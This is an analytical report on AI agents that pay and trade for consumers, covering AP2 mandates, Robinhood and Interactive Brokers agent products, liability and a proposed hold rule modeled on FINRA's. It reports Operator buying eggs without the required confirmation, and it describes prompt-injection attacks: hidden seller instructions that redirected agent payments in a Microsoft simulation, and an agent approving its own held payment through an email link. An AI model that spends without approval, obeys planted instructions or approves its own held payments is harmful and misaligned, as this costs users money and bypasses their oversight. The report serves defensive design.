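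Eco, another payments company, describes the steps that follow. The agent sends the payment mandate to a credential provider, such as a digital wallet, which checks it and returns a payment credential. The agent passes this credential and the checkout mandate to the shop, which confirms that the checkout matches the one it created, then starts the payment through its payment processor. Receipts for the checkout and the payment complete the record, and the money reaches the shop as it would for any other purchase.

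A customer who expects to be asleep when a sale opens can sign "open" mandates beforehand. These contain limits, such as which shops the agent may use and which items it may buy, instead of a finished cart. In AP2's *Flow Examples*, the agent later assembles the cart, the shop creates a signed checkout and asks for a suitable mandate, and the agent selects one whose limits fit, without anyone asking the customer again.

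If the shop charges €260, no mandate covers the purchase, so the agent should have to ask the user for a new signature. If he doesn't answer, the agent doesn't buy the sneakers. The first version of AP2 also let the user or the shop start a "step-up challenge", an extra check before the payment.

The limits in a signed mandate protect the buyer only against mistakes he anticipated. If he forgot to specify a size, the agent could buy the wrong one within the terms he signed. The mandate would then help the shop more than the buyer, because the parties can use it as evidence in a dispute. Worldline tells merchants that a signed mandate gives them "cryptographic certainty" that the agent has authority to act.

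In one variant of AP2, the company that provides the agent signs with its own key instead of the customer's. That signature proves what the company recorded as the customer's instruction, which is weaker evidence of what the customer wanted.

### An agent with its own credit card

Robinhood opened its platform to customers' own AI agents on May 27, 2026. In its launch statement, Robinhood (2026) gave the example of a pet owner who asks an agent to buy a durable, highly rated dog toy for no more than $30.

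She first connects the agent to Robinhood through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI agents use outside services. She then creates a virtual credit card for it. According to Robinhood's help page *Agentic Credit Card*, she can require the agent to get her approval for each purchase, or she can turn approvals off, in which case she must set a monthly limit.

Robinhood supplies only the card details, so the agent finds a toy and reaches the shop's checkout page on its own. If the customer has approvals turned on, she gets a notification and approves or refuses the purchase in Robinhood's banking app. If they are off, the agent can complete the purchase without her as long as it stays within the monthly limit. Either way, the charge goes on her credit card bill. She can delete the virtual card at any time, and Fortune (2026) reported that she can also get alerts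 for purchases above an amount she chooses.

Robinhood's help page doesn't cover what happens if she ignores the request, including how long the agent would wait and whether it could ask again. The purchase presumably fails, since it needs her approval.

Robinhood's monthly limit is a much cruder control than an AP2 mandate. Suppose a customer sets the limit at $500 and tells the agent to spend at most $30 on a toy. If the agent misread a price and spent $300, the card would still work, because the $30 maximum is only an instruction to the agent. Under AP2, she could put the $30 maximum in a signed mandate that other companies check. Robinhood could get closer to this by offering a limit for each purchase as well as for each month.

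### Trades that wait, and trades that don't

Robinhood launched agent trading on the same day as the card. In September it added agents that customers can set up without technical knowledge and offered them to all of its roughly 29 million customers (Roberts, 2026, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*).

A Robinhood customer who wants an agent to buy $200 of Ford stock first moves money into a separate account, the only one where the agent can trade. If she has approvals turned on, the agent prepares the order and she reviews it before Robinhood places it. Otherwise, the order goes to the market and she hears about it afterwards. The trade normally settles on the business day after the order is filled.

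Sources differ on whether approvals are on by default. Roberts described confirmation as something users "can also opt for", while Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work*, a product page from late October, describes approvals as "turned on by default". The product page is newer and comes from the firm itself, so it is probably right about Robinhood's own agents.

Customers who connect an outside agent may have less protection. The comparison site Finder reported that Robinhood was still rolling out trade approvals for these agents after launching its own agent. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists separate tools for simulating and placing an order. It warns that an agent can trade without confirmation if the customer has told it not to ask. Where Robinhood doesn't enforce approval, the customer relies on the agent to ask before trading.

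Even an enforced confirmation may not involve a person. Tastytrade, another brokerage firm, acknowledges in its documentation that its confirmation token proves only that nobody altered the order, not that a human approved it.

The separate account limits the money at risk, but a connected agent can still read the balances, holdings and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts, according to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*. A customer who puts $500 in the agent's account could therefore expose the details of her $400,000 retirement account to the agent's provider.

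Approvals also fit poorly with overnight trading, which Robinhood advertises. Customers will be able to set up "Loops", in which an agent looks for opportunities while they sleep. If approvals are on and the agent tries to sell at 3 a.m., the order has to wait until the customer wakes up. Robinhood doesn't say whether the request would expire or whether the customer could still approve it at 8 a.m., when the price may be quite different. Requests should probably expire within minutes, or the customer should have to confirm the new price.

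When Interactive Brokers connected Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to customer accounts on June 1, it promised in the headline of its announcement that "The Client Approves Every Trade" (Interactive Brokers, 2026). Finance Magnates' *Claude Powers Nine of Ten Broker AI Agents* placed the firm at the cautious end of the market that month. On October 21, the firm introduced Autonomous Trading, which lets an agent trade without approval for each order (Interactive Brokers, 2026).

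Interactive Brokers' *AI-Powered Portfolio Analysis & Trading Tools* describes both arrangements, which now exist side by side. In the standard version, the agent can only prepare an order. The client reviews and submits it, so no trade happens if the client does nothing.

Autonomous Trading, by contrast, lets the agent trade on the client's instructions without asking for approval each time. Suppose a client moves $5,000 into an "AI Partition", a part of the account set aside for the agent, and asks the agent to buy selected shares and sell any that fall 15% below their purchase price. The agent buys 50 shares at $40 each, for $2,000. If the price falls to $34, it can sell them for a loss of $300. The client gets a notification after the trade.

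The firm limits the damage mainly by restricting what the agent can do. The agent can't sell short, buy penny stocks or trade with borrowed money, and the firm slows the agent's orders. The service is open only to individual accounts without margin borrowing. To qualify, a client must complete a 12-question knowledge check or make at least ten trades over two weeks, approving each one.

Ten approvals are some evidence that a client understands how the system works, but not good evidence that the agent can safely trade without approval. Ten ordinary trades over two calm weeks may not show how it behaves when prices fall sharply.

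A worried client can disconnect the agent, but has to cancel its pending or partly filled orders separately. The agent can place only day orders, which expire at the end of the trading day, so a forgotten order shouldn't stay open for long.

Interactive Brokers also warns that clients who link an agent that works through a web browser give it full control of the account, "without any controls or limits". If a client put $5,000 in the partition but then let a browser agent log in to the main account, none of the restrictions would apply.

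| System and setting | What the agent can do without asking | If the customer doesn't answer |
|---|---|---|
| AP2, customer present | Prepare a cart | No purchase |
| AP2, open mandates | Buy within signed limits | The purchase goes ahead if it fits the limits |
| Robinhood card, approvals on | Find an item and reach the checkout | Not explained; presumably no purchase |
| Robinhood card, approvals off | Buy within a monthly limit | Nobody asks |
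| Robinhood's own trading agents, approvals on | Research and prepare a trade | Not explained; presumably no trade |
| Interactive Brokers, standard | Research and prepare an order | No trade |
| Interactive Brokers, autonomous | Trade permitted products with the partition's cash | Nobody asks |

None of these approval steps depends on suspicion. When approvals are on, the customer has to approve a $12 book the same way as a $1,200 camera, and when they are off, an odd purchase within the limit can go through unnoticed. If a payment "looks off", Robinhood offers to review what the customer asked for and what the agent did, but it describes this as help with resolving disputes, not as a pause before the payment.

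### Who pays for an agent's mistake

Both brokerage firms' terms make customers bear losses from an AI agent's actions. Robinhood makes card customers "solely responsible" for transactions that result from their instructions to an agent, and says trading customers assume all risk for the agent's orders. Interactive Brokers holds clients responsible for every order submitted through their account, while acknowledging that AI may submit orders they didn't intend.

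A firm's terms can't remove rights that federal law gives consumers, but those rights were designed mainly for cases of theft. Regulation E, which covers electronic payments from consumers' bank accounts, limits a customer's losses when someone else makes a payment without authority and the customer gets no benefit from it. The limit depends on how quickly the customer reports the payment. Robinhood's *How long do I have to file a spending account dispute?* tells customers to act within 60 days of the statement that shows the payment.

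If a criminal steals the login details that an agent uses and empties the account, the customer should have a good claim. A claim is harder to make when the agent itself makes a mistake. Suppose a customer asks an agent to buy one $200 printer and it buys ten. She gave the agent access to her money, and it used that access for roughly the purpose she intended.

If a customer gives her card to a relative who spends more than she allowed, the official commentary on Regulation E makes her fully liable until she tells the bank that the relative no longer has permission. By analogy, the customer would owe $2,000 for the printers, though she might be able to return nine of them. The analogy isn't exact because the regulation defines a "person" as a human being or an organization, and an AI agent is neither. A court might treat the agent as a tool the customer was using, which would probably lead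 to the same result.

Manipulation is the least settled case. A dishonest seller might hide text on a web page that causes the agent to pay for something the customer never wanted or approved. She could argue that the payment was unauthorized because the seller obtained it by fraud. The bank could answer that she had given the agent permission to pay.

Robinhood's agent card is a credit card, so federal law limits the cardholder's liability for unauthorized use to $50. But it is hard to prove a charge was unauthorized when the agent had permission to use the card. Cardholders can also dispute a charge for goods that never arrived, which would help if the agent paid a fake shop.

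Regulation E excludes transfers made mainly to buy or sell regulated securities, so it doesn't cover trades. A customer whose agent buys the wrong shares would have to make a claim against the brokerage firm or the AI company, probably in arbitration, and the terms she accepted would count against her. Roberts reported that legal liability for agents' trades was still unclear. Robinhood doesn't consider hosting an agent to be financial advice, and it compares acting on the agent's suggestions to asking a friend or the internet. That comparison is weak when the agent places the order itself, which a friend without access to the account can't do.

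An approval step can therefore weaken the customer's legal position. If she taps "approve" on the order for ten printers without noticing the quantity, she will find it much harder to argue that she never authorized it.

### What regulators have said

FINRA (2025) added a section on generative AI to its annual oversight report for 2026, published in December 2025. A summary by the law firm Debevoise, *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), lists first the risk that AI agents might act without human validation or go beyond what the user intended or had authority to allow.

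FINRA did not require an approval step. Another law firm, DLA Piper (2025), read the report as expecting "at least some level of human oversight" when firms use generative AI, but noted that it presented its specific suggestions for agents as steps firms "may want to consider".

In January 2026, FINRA's chief regulatory operations officer, Ruppert, published *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a post based on conversations with member firms. He described agents that analyze markets and execute trades with "varying levels of human oversight", and others that detect fraud or write software. The post created no new requirements, and Ruppert reminded firms that existing rules apply whatever technology they use.

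The brokerage firms launched their services a few months later. In June, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee asked SEC Chairman Paul Atkins for the agency's view. According to Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*, they wrote that agent trading on retail platforms raised serious questions about investor protection and the accountability of AI developers.

FINRA published its newest report, for 2027, on December 7, 2026. According to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026), FINRA suggests that firms give AI agents narrow access to their systems, keep detailed logs and make clear who has authority to shut an agent down. It also suggests keeping agents out of trading, payment and account-modification systems altogether.

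Taken literally, the last suggestion would rule out the products that Robinhood and Interactive Brokers now sell. FINRA was probably thinking of staff who use agents for their firm's own work. A quarter of member firms have told FINRA that they use generative AI tools, twice the share of a year earlier. When a customer connects her own agent, the firm can argue that she is the one trading.

That argument is reasonable for an outside agent that a skilled customer has built and connected herself, but less convincing for one that the firm offers in its own app, with a choice of models and a button to start. FINRA should say which of its suggestions apply to customers' agents. A firm reading the 2027 report could conclude either that agents shouldn't have access to a trading system or that the advice doesn't apply to its most popular new product.

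### Whether people read what they approve

An approval step helps only if the customer notices when something is wrong, and that depends heavily on how many requests they receive. In September, Robinhood told Roberts that more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for agents and that agents were transacting on its platform nearly 30 million times a day. That is about 200 transactions per account per day.

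Most of these actions are very unlikely to be trades, and a few very active customers may account for many of them. But someone who had to approve 200 actions a day and spent ten seconds on each would need about 33 minutes, and few people would keep reading carefully for long.

Studies of other software prompts suggest that many people don't read them even when there are far fewer. *Android Permissions* (Felt et al., 2012) surveyed 308 Android users and observed another 25 in a laboratory. In each group, only 17% paid attention to the permissions list when installing an app. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant.

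People may take more care when a prompt mentions $300 than when it mentions access to their contacts, and the prompt's design also matters. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt analyzed more than 25 million security warnings shown by Firefox and Chrome. Users ignored about 10% of Firefox's warnings about malicious sites, but about 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections. So people don't approve everything, and a rare, specific warning about an obvious danger can work well.

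This is a reason to ask for approval less often. A customer might let an agent spend up to $50 at shops she already uses, and require approval for a new shop or a larger amount. She would then see perhaps two requests a week instead of thirty, and each would involve something worth checking. Robinhood's card only lets her require approval for every purchase or for none, though it also offers alerts that don't stop the payment.

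Sometimes an agent doesn't ask for approval when it should. In February 2025, the *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, an early agent from OpenAI, to find cheap eggs. It bought a dozen and had them delivered, for $31.43 in total, without asking him. OpenAI had designed Operator to get confirmation before a purchase, and acknowledged that the safeguard had failed. Today's agents are far more capable, but the model wasn't the only weakness. The safeguard also relied on the agent to recognize that it was about to spend money. A payment company that withholds the card details until the customer approves doesn't rely on the agent's judgment in this way.

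Manipulated agents are a harder problem. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft simulated a market where AI agents shopped and paid for customers while other agents acted for the sellers. Some sellers tried to manipulate the buying agents with fake credentials or hidden instructions. Several models, including GPT-4o, could be made to send all their payments to the dishonest sellers, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted the attacks. These models are old as of late 2026, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current agents.

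The same experiment also found that the agents strongly preferred the first offer they received, so replying fast gave a seller 10 to 30 times as much advantage as having a better product. A customer would struggle to catch this at the approval step. If her agent proposes a $90 plumber with good reviews, the request looks sensible, and she has no way of knowing that a minute later a better plumber offered to do the job for $60.

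Approval steps are therefore likely to work best against errors that are visible on the screen, such as an order for ten printers instead of one. Brokerage firms could measure how often customers catch even these errors by occasionally showing them, in a practice account, an order that contradicts their instructions and counting how many approve it. Interactive Brokers could add a few such orders to the trial period in which clients approve ten trades, and keep anyone who misses them on the standard version for longer.

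## Would the brokerage rules work for AI agents?

The brokerage rules are a good guide to who should pause an AI agent's payment and who should be told about it, but a poor guide to how long the pause should last and what should happen when it ends. The closest match in the rules is the nephew who uses a power of attorney to request $60,000 from his aunt's account. Like an agent, he has permission to give instructions and can misuse it without the account's owner knowing.

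Nobody appears to have published a comparison between FINRA's hold rule and a pause on AI agents. Researchers, lawyers and officials have proposed other kinds of pause and some alternatives to pausing.

### What people have proposed for agents

Two technical designs hold individual actions. *AESP* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents' transactions, checks each action against a set of rules and queues any that break a rule for a human to approve, reject or change. If nobody answers by the deadline (30 minutes by default), the request fails. In *Right to History* (2026), a design for recording and controlling what agents do, certain kinds of action always wait for a human, and the agent can do other work in the meantime.

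*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, considers agents from different organizations that deal with one another. It recommends explicit approval before an agent commits to anything irreversible or high-value. It also suggests cancellation periods for high-value commitments, but warns that these work "only at human speed".

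Another option is to let the payment go through and reverse it later. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) discusses standard ways of reversing agents' actions, much as banks void fraudulent transactions, but warns that reviewing reversal requests could take a lot of human or AI labor. Reversal suits a $40 card purchase from a shop that accepts returns, but it does little for a wire transfer once the recipient has moved the money. Holds are therefore most useful for payments that are hard to recover.

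Lawmakers have concentrated on agents' access to platforms. Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on July 21, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). A June discussion draft, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), would let a large online platform shut out an agent that repeatedly facilitates fraud or fails its security standards. That stops the agent altogether, which is more like canceling the nephew's power of attorney than holding his wire. The draft also covers only platforms with more than 50 million US customers, which would exclude Robinhood, with about 29 million.

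British regulators are at an earlier stage. *The Mills Review*, from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms' conduct, recommended a framework for agents that covers consent, identity, control and liability. PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reported in October that the FCA plans to develop one. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the Bank of England has raised the need for "kill switches" to protect markets from system-wide harm. A kill switch would be too broad a measure for a single unusual payment.

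The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) describes a two-day symposium where American banks discussed the problem with technology companies, regulators and consumer advocates. The paper's main suggestions range from licensing AI providers to a dispute system like the one for credit reports, but they don't include pausing suspicious payments.

### The rule, clause by clause

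The last two columns of this table are inferences from the brokerage rule, not anyone's published proposal.

| Clause | Brokerage hold | Hold on an AI agent | Does the clause carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Reasonable belief that someone is exploiting an older or impaired customer | Reasonable belief that a payment goes beyond what the user allowed, or that someone has manipulated the agent | The standard does, but the definition doesn't |
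| Who places it | Supervisory, compliance or legal staff at the firm | Software at the firm holding the money, then staff | Mostly |
| Notice | Everyone authorized on the account and the trusted contact, except suspects | The user first, and the trusted contact only if the user doesn't answer | Yes, in a different order |
| Scope | The suspicious payment or trade | The suspicious payment, or a linked set of trades | Mostly |
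| Time limit | Up to 55 business days without an outside extension | Minutes for a trade, and up to two business days for a payment | Only the idea of a fixed limit |
| Expiry | The firm loses its protection and usually has to pay | The firm cancels the payment, and the user can send it herself | No |
| Records | The request, reasons, notices and review | The same, plus the user's original permission and her answer | Yes |
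| Liability | Protection from charges under three FINRA rules | Protection for a short, careful hold | Yes, but it may not be enough |

### The nephew and the agent

Part of FINRA's existing rule might already cover some AI agents. Its definition of financial exploitation includes acts or omissions "by a person", which an AI agent isn't, but it also includes wrongful or unauthorized use of the customer's money, without specifying who must do it. If a 78-year-old customer's AI agent tried to send $4,000 from her account against her instructions, the firm could argue that the payment was an attempted unauthorized use and hold it.

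That argument is untested, and it wouldn't help a healthy 40-year-old, whom the rule doesn't protect. FINRA's proposed short delay would cover her, but only if a third party had deceived someone. It might apply when hidden text on a web page tricks her agent into paying a criminal, but not when the agent misreads a price.

When an AI agent requests a payment, the main difference from an ordinary brokerage hold is that the customer may not want the payment. A customer who has fallen for a scam often insists on paying, so the firm has to override her wishes to protect her. With an agent's request, the firm can ask the customer whether she wants the payment and, if she does, can end the hold within a minute. This removes most of the objection about autonomy, because the hold helps the firm follow her wishes.

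The nephew's case falls between these two. The firm can ask the aunt privately about the wire, but she may depend on him for care or be afraid of him. An agent's user rarely has such reasons to protect the agent. The user's answer can still be wrong, since people approve things without reading them, and a scammer may have persuaded her to give the agent its instructions. If she confirms the payment and the firm still suspects fraud, it should treat the payment as her own request and use its ordinary powers.

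The law gives firms little reason to question a representative's instructions. Under traditional agency law, a third party can usually rely on someone who appears to have authority. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that this puts the risk of misconduct on the person who appointed the representative. A similar rule applies to credit cards. According to the law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a payment counts as authorized if whoever started it had apparent authority, and this arguably covers an agent that exceeded its instructions.

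These principles make sense for a shop, which can't investigate every buyer's representative. But they leave the customer exposed to losses, and the Consumer Bankers Association notes that it is legally unclear whether AI tools count as agents. A hold rule could work before courts settle that question, because it could depend on what the firm reasonably believed when it stopped the payment, regardless of who would have borne the loss.

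### What the firm can see

A firm needs to know an agent's instructions to tell whether the agent has exceeded them. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a report on a banking conference in November, points out that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorized. A $300 payment looks the same to that bank whether the shopper allowed $300 or $30.

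*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes a way for third parties to check automatically what a user has authorized an agent to do. AP2's signed limits serve a similar purpose for purchases. If the firm receives such a limit, set at $30, it can reject a $300 payment even if nothing about it looks suspicious. It would need a hold only for payments that are within the limit but look wrong, such as ten identical orders in a minute or a payment to a familiar builder's name at a new bank account.

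An unwise purchase alone shouldn't trigger a hold. If a user tells an agent to choose a lamp for under $80 and it picks an ugly one, the firm should let the payment through.

The brokerage firm also has to know that an agent is acting. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the AI AGENT Act as giving agents a separate "door" into a platform, and notes that the bill doesn't address agents that control a user's browser and act as the user. Such an agent may look exactly like the customer to the brokerage firm. The firm then couldn't apply a rule for agents and would have to depend on its general fraud checks.

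### Who pauses the payment, and who hears about it

The firm that holds the money is the right one to pause a payment. A manipulated agent may ignore its instruction to ask before paying, but it can't make a bank release a wire. AI companies also have a legal reason to leave this job to banks and brokerage firms. The law firm Fenwick's *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?* explains that a platform with meaningful control over the movement of users' funds may need a money-transmission license, even if it has that control only to prevent fraud.

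A hold at one firm won't always stop a payment, because the agent may have another way to pay. If the firm tells the agent that a held wire has failed, the agent might use the customer's credit card instead to finish its task. The firm should therefore report the wire as pending, and its message to the customer should suggest that she check her other accounts.

FINRA allows only specified kinds of staff to decide to place a hold. Waiting for them would be too slow for payments that leave in seconds, so software would have to start the hold and a person would have to approve anything longer than a few hours. British firms may need a human reviewer anyway. The law firm Freshfields (2026) notes that people in the UK generally have the right to request human review of automated decisions, and an automatic hold might count as such a decision.

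Rule 2165 lets the firm leave a suspected exploiter out of its notices. Leaving out an AI agent is partly a technical problem, because many agents can read their users' email. If the firm emails the customer an "approve" link, the agent might open it and approve its own payment. The firm needs a channel that the agent can't operate, such as a phone prompt that requires the customer's fingerprint. *AESP* deals with this by requiring the human's answer to carry their own digital signature.

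Under the June draft of the AI AGENT Act, a platform that denies an agent access over a security failure must send the reasons to the agent's provider. That is sensible because the provider can fix a security flaw. But the user has to be the first to hear about a suspicious payment, because only she knows what she wanted.

### Holding one payment for a short time

Brokerage firms must keep paying a customer's ordinary bills during a hold. The same principle works for agents. If the firm suspects a $4,800 invoice, it has no reason to stop the agent from paying a $92 electricity bill.

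Trades are harder to separate. Suppose a user tells an agent to move $5,000 from a share fund to a bond fund. The firm should hold both orders or neither. Holding only the purchase would leave her with cash she meant to invest, and holding only the sale might leave her without enough money for the purchase.

A hold of 15 business days would defeat the purpose of most agents. See and Tan (2026) argue in *Compliance-Aware Agentic Payments on Stablecoin Rails* that the benefits of real-time agent payments are unlikely to appear at scale if compliance checks remain slow and manual. That is a good objection to long holds and to holds on every transaction. It is much weaker against a two-hour hold on a first payment to a new plumber, because the plumber probably wouldn't notice the delay.

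Holding an agent's trade, like a brokerage hold, can cost the user money if the price moves, even within half an hour. Limits on size and price are therefore better than holds for most trades. If an order still looks wrong, the firm should ask the user at once and cancel the order if she doesn't answer within a few minutes, so that it can't go through later at a price nobody has checked.

A hold on an agent's payment should also end differently. A brokerage firm usually has to pay when a hold ends because it can't keep refusing to give a customer her own money. When an agent requests a payment and the user doesn't answer, canceling it leaves her with the money, and she can still make the payment herself later. *AESP*'s rule, which treats no answer as a refusal, is therefore a better model here than FINRA's. Regular bills such as a mortgage need an exception, since a canceled payment could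 lead to a late fee. Once she has approved the lender's account and the usual amount, the firm should let those payments through.

### The false alarms

State securities regulators received about 6,500 reports of suspected exploitation in 2024. A firm that screened every payment by AI agents could flag more payments than that in a day.

All the numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose agents make a million payments a day through one large firm, and one in 10,000 is harmful. That is 100 harmful payments. The firm's software catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones:

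- true alarms: 100 × 0.90 = 90
- false alarms: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

Only one alarm in 112 is real, even though the software is right about 99% of the time. If staff spend five minutes on each alarm, they need about 840 hours a day, or 105 people working eight-hour shifts. After a hundred false alarms in a row, a tired reviewer could easily approve the action that set off the real one.

The firm can reduce the work by screening fewer payments. Suppose 90% of all payments are for $50 or less, but only 30 of the 100 harmful ones are. If the firm screens only payments above $50, it has 100,000 to check, 70 of them harmful. Suppose also that 80,000 of those 100,000 go to payees the user has paid before or approved, and only ten of the 80,000 are harmful. The firm could then screen just the 20,000 payments to new payees, which include the other 60 harmful ones.

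Reviews of flagged payments could also have tiers. Software would prompt the user about any flagged payment above $50, and staff would get involved only if the payee is new.

| What the firm screens | Harmful payments flagged | False alarms | Staff time per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every payment | 90 | 9,999 | About 840 hours |
| Payments above $50 | 63 | 999 | About 89 hours |
| Payments above $50 to new payees | 54 | 199 | About 21 hours |
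| Payments above $50, in tiers | 63 | 999 | About 21 hours |

The tiers catch as many harmful payments as the $50 limit alone and take less than a quarter of the staff time. Users do some of the work instead, so a few harmful payments will get through when someone taps "yes" without looking.

The $50 limit leaves 30 harmful payments a day unscreened, but together they can't cost more than $1,500. A manipulated agent could get around the limit by making twenty payments of $49, so the firm also needs a cap on the daily total. A separate account for the agent, like Robinhood's, similarly limits how much it can spend. Payee lists won't catch an agent that orders ten printers instead of one from a shop the customer always uses.

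Real alarms would also come in bursts, because one malicious web page can mislead many agents. Reid and colleagues cite an assessment that found 506 attempts to plant instructions for agents on a single social platform in 72 hours. Those instructions weren't mainly about payments, but someone could use the same method to direct thousands of payments to one account. But if 2,000 agents suddenly try to pay the same new account, staff can investigate the account once instead of reviewing 2,000 payments.

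### Whether a safe harbor is enough

A firm that pauses an agent's payment risks a complaint if the user misses a sale or a deadline. A safe harbor would reduce that risk, as it does for brokerage holds. But it wouldn't give the firm a reason to spend money on reviews.

If staff time costs $40 an hour, screening every payment in the invented example would cost about $374 for each harmful payment caught, while using tiers would cost about $13. If the average harmful payment is $1,000, the tiers are worth having. But a firm whose terms make the customer bear the loss would pay the $13 and gain only some goodwill.

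Most of the firms that answered FINRA's survey had never placed a temporary hold, even though the rule allowed it. Optional holds on AI agents' financial actions could easily go unused too.

Changing who bears the losses would change firms' incentives. A New York enforcement attorney at the November conference argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, PYMNTS reported. That would encourage providers to build better agents, but it wouldn't give the bank a reason to stop a payment. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the AI AGENT Act doesn't settle how to divide losses among users, sellers, platforms and providers.

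A narrow duty would be more reliable. Regulators could require firms to pause an agent's payment when it is large, hard to reverse and going to a new payee, and give firms a safe harbor for other short holds. A mistaken hold would usually do little harm, because the customer could end it with one tap.

Firms might also misuse the power to pause transactions. Robinhood offers its own agents and lets customers connect outside ones, so a firm in its position could flag rival agents more often and make them seem unreliable. Similarly, there is a worry that a brokerage firm might use a hold to keep a customer from moving an account elsewhere. Records should show which company's agent made each request and how the user answered. Regulators could use these records to compare agents and see how often holds stopped payments that users wanted.

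### One payment from start to finish

Suppose a 52-year-old woman is having her kitchen rebuilt. She keeps cash at a brokerage firm and has authorized an AI agent to pay her builder's invoices, up to $5,000 each. She has named her brother as her trusted contact.

At 2:10 p.m. on a Friday, the agent receives an invoice that appears to come from the builder, with new bank details. The agent asks the firm to wire $4,800. The amount is within her limit, but the firm's software detects that the builder's name is now paired with an account she has never paid. The software holds the wire and reports it to the agent as pending. The agent's other payments, including her electricity bill, continue.

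The firm immediately sends a prompt to her phone, and she can answer it only with her fingerprint. The prompt shows the builder's name, the amount and the last digits of the new account. She can approve the payment, cancel it, or cancel it and disconnect the agent.

She doesn't answer because she is on a flight to Lisbon. At 4:10 p.m. a member of the firm's fraud team takes over. He calls her and gets her voicemail. He tries to ask the receiving bank about the account, but it has closed for the weekend. He has good reason to be suspicious but no proof, so he keeps the hold in place and records why.

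At 6 p.m. he calls her brother. He explains that the firm needs to reach her about a payment, but doesn't mention the amount or the builder, because her brother can help without knowing either. Her brother says she lands Saturday morning and gives him the number of her hotel. As a trusted contact, her brother can't approve or cancel the wire.

She sees the prompt when she lands and calls the builder on the number she has used before. He hasn't changed banks. She cancels the payment and removes the agent's permission to pay new accounts. The firm gives the receiving bank the details of the false account and adds her answer to its record of the hold.

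If the builder really had changed banks, she would have approved the wire and he would have been paid on Monday instead of Friday. If she had stayed out of reach, the hold would have ended at 2:10 p.m. on Tuesday, two business days after it began. The firm would then have canceled the wire and left the $4,800 in her account. An honest builder might have been annoyed, but she could still have paid him when she got back.
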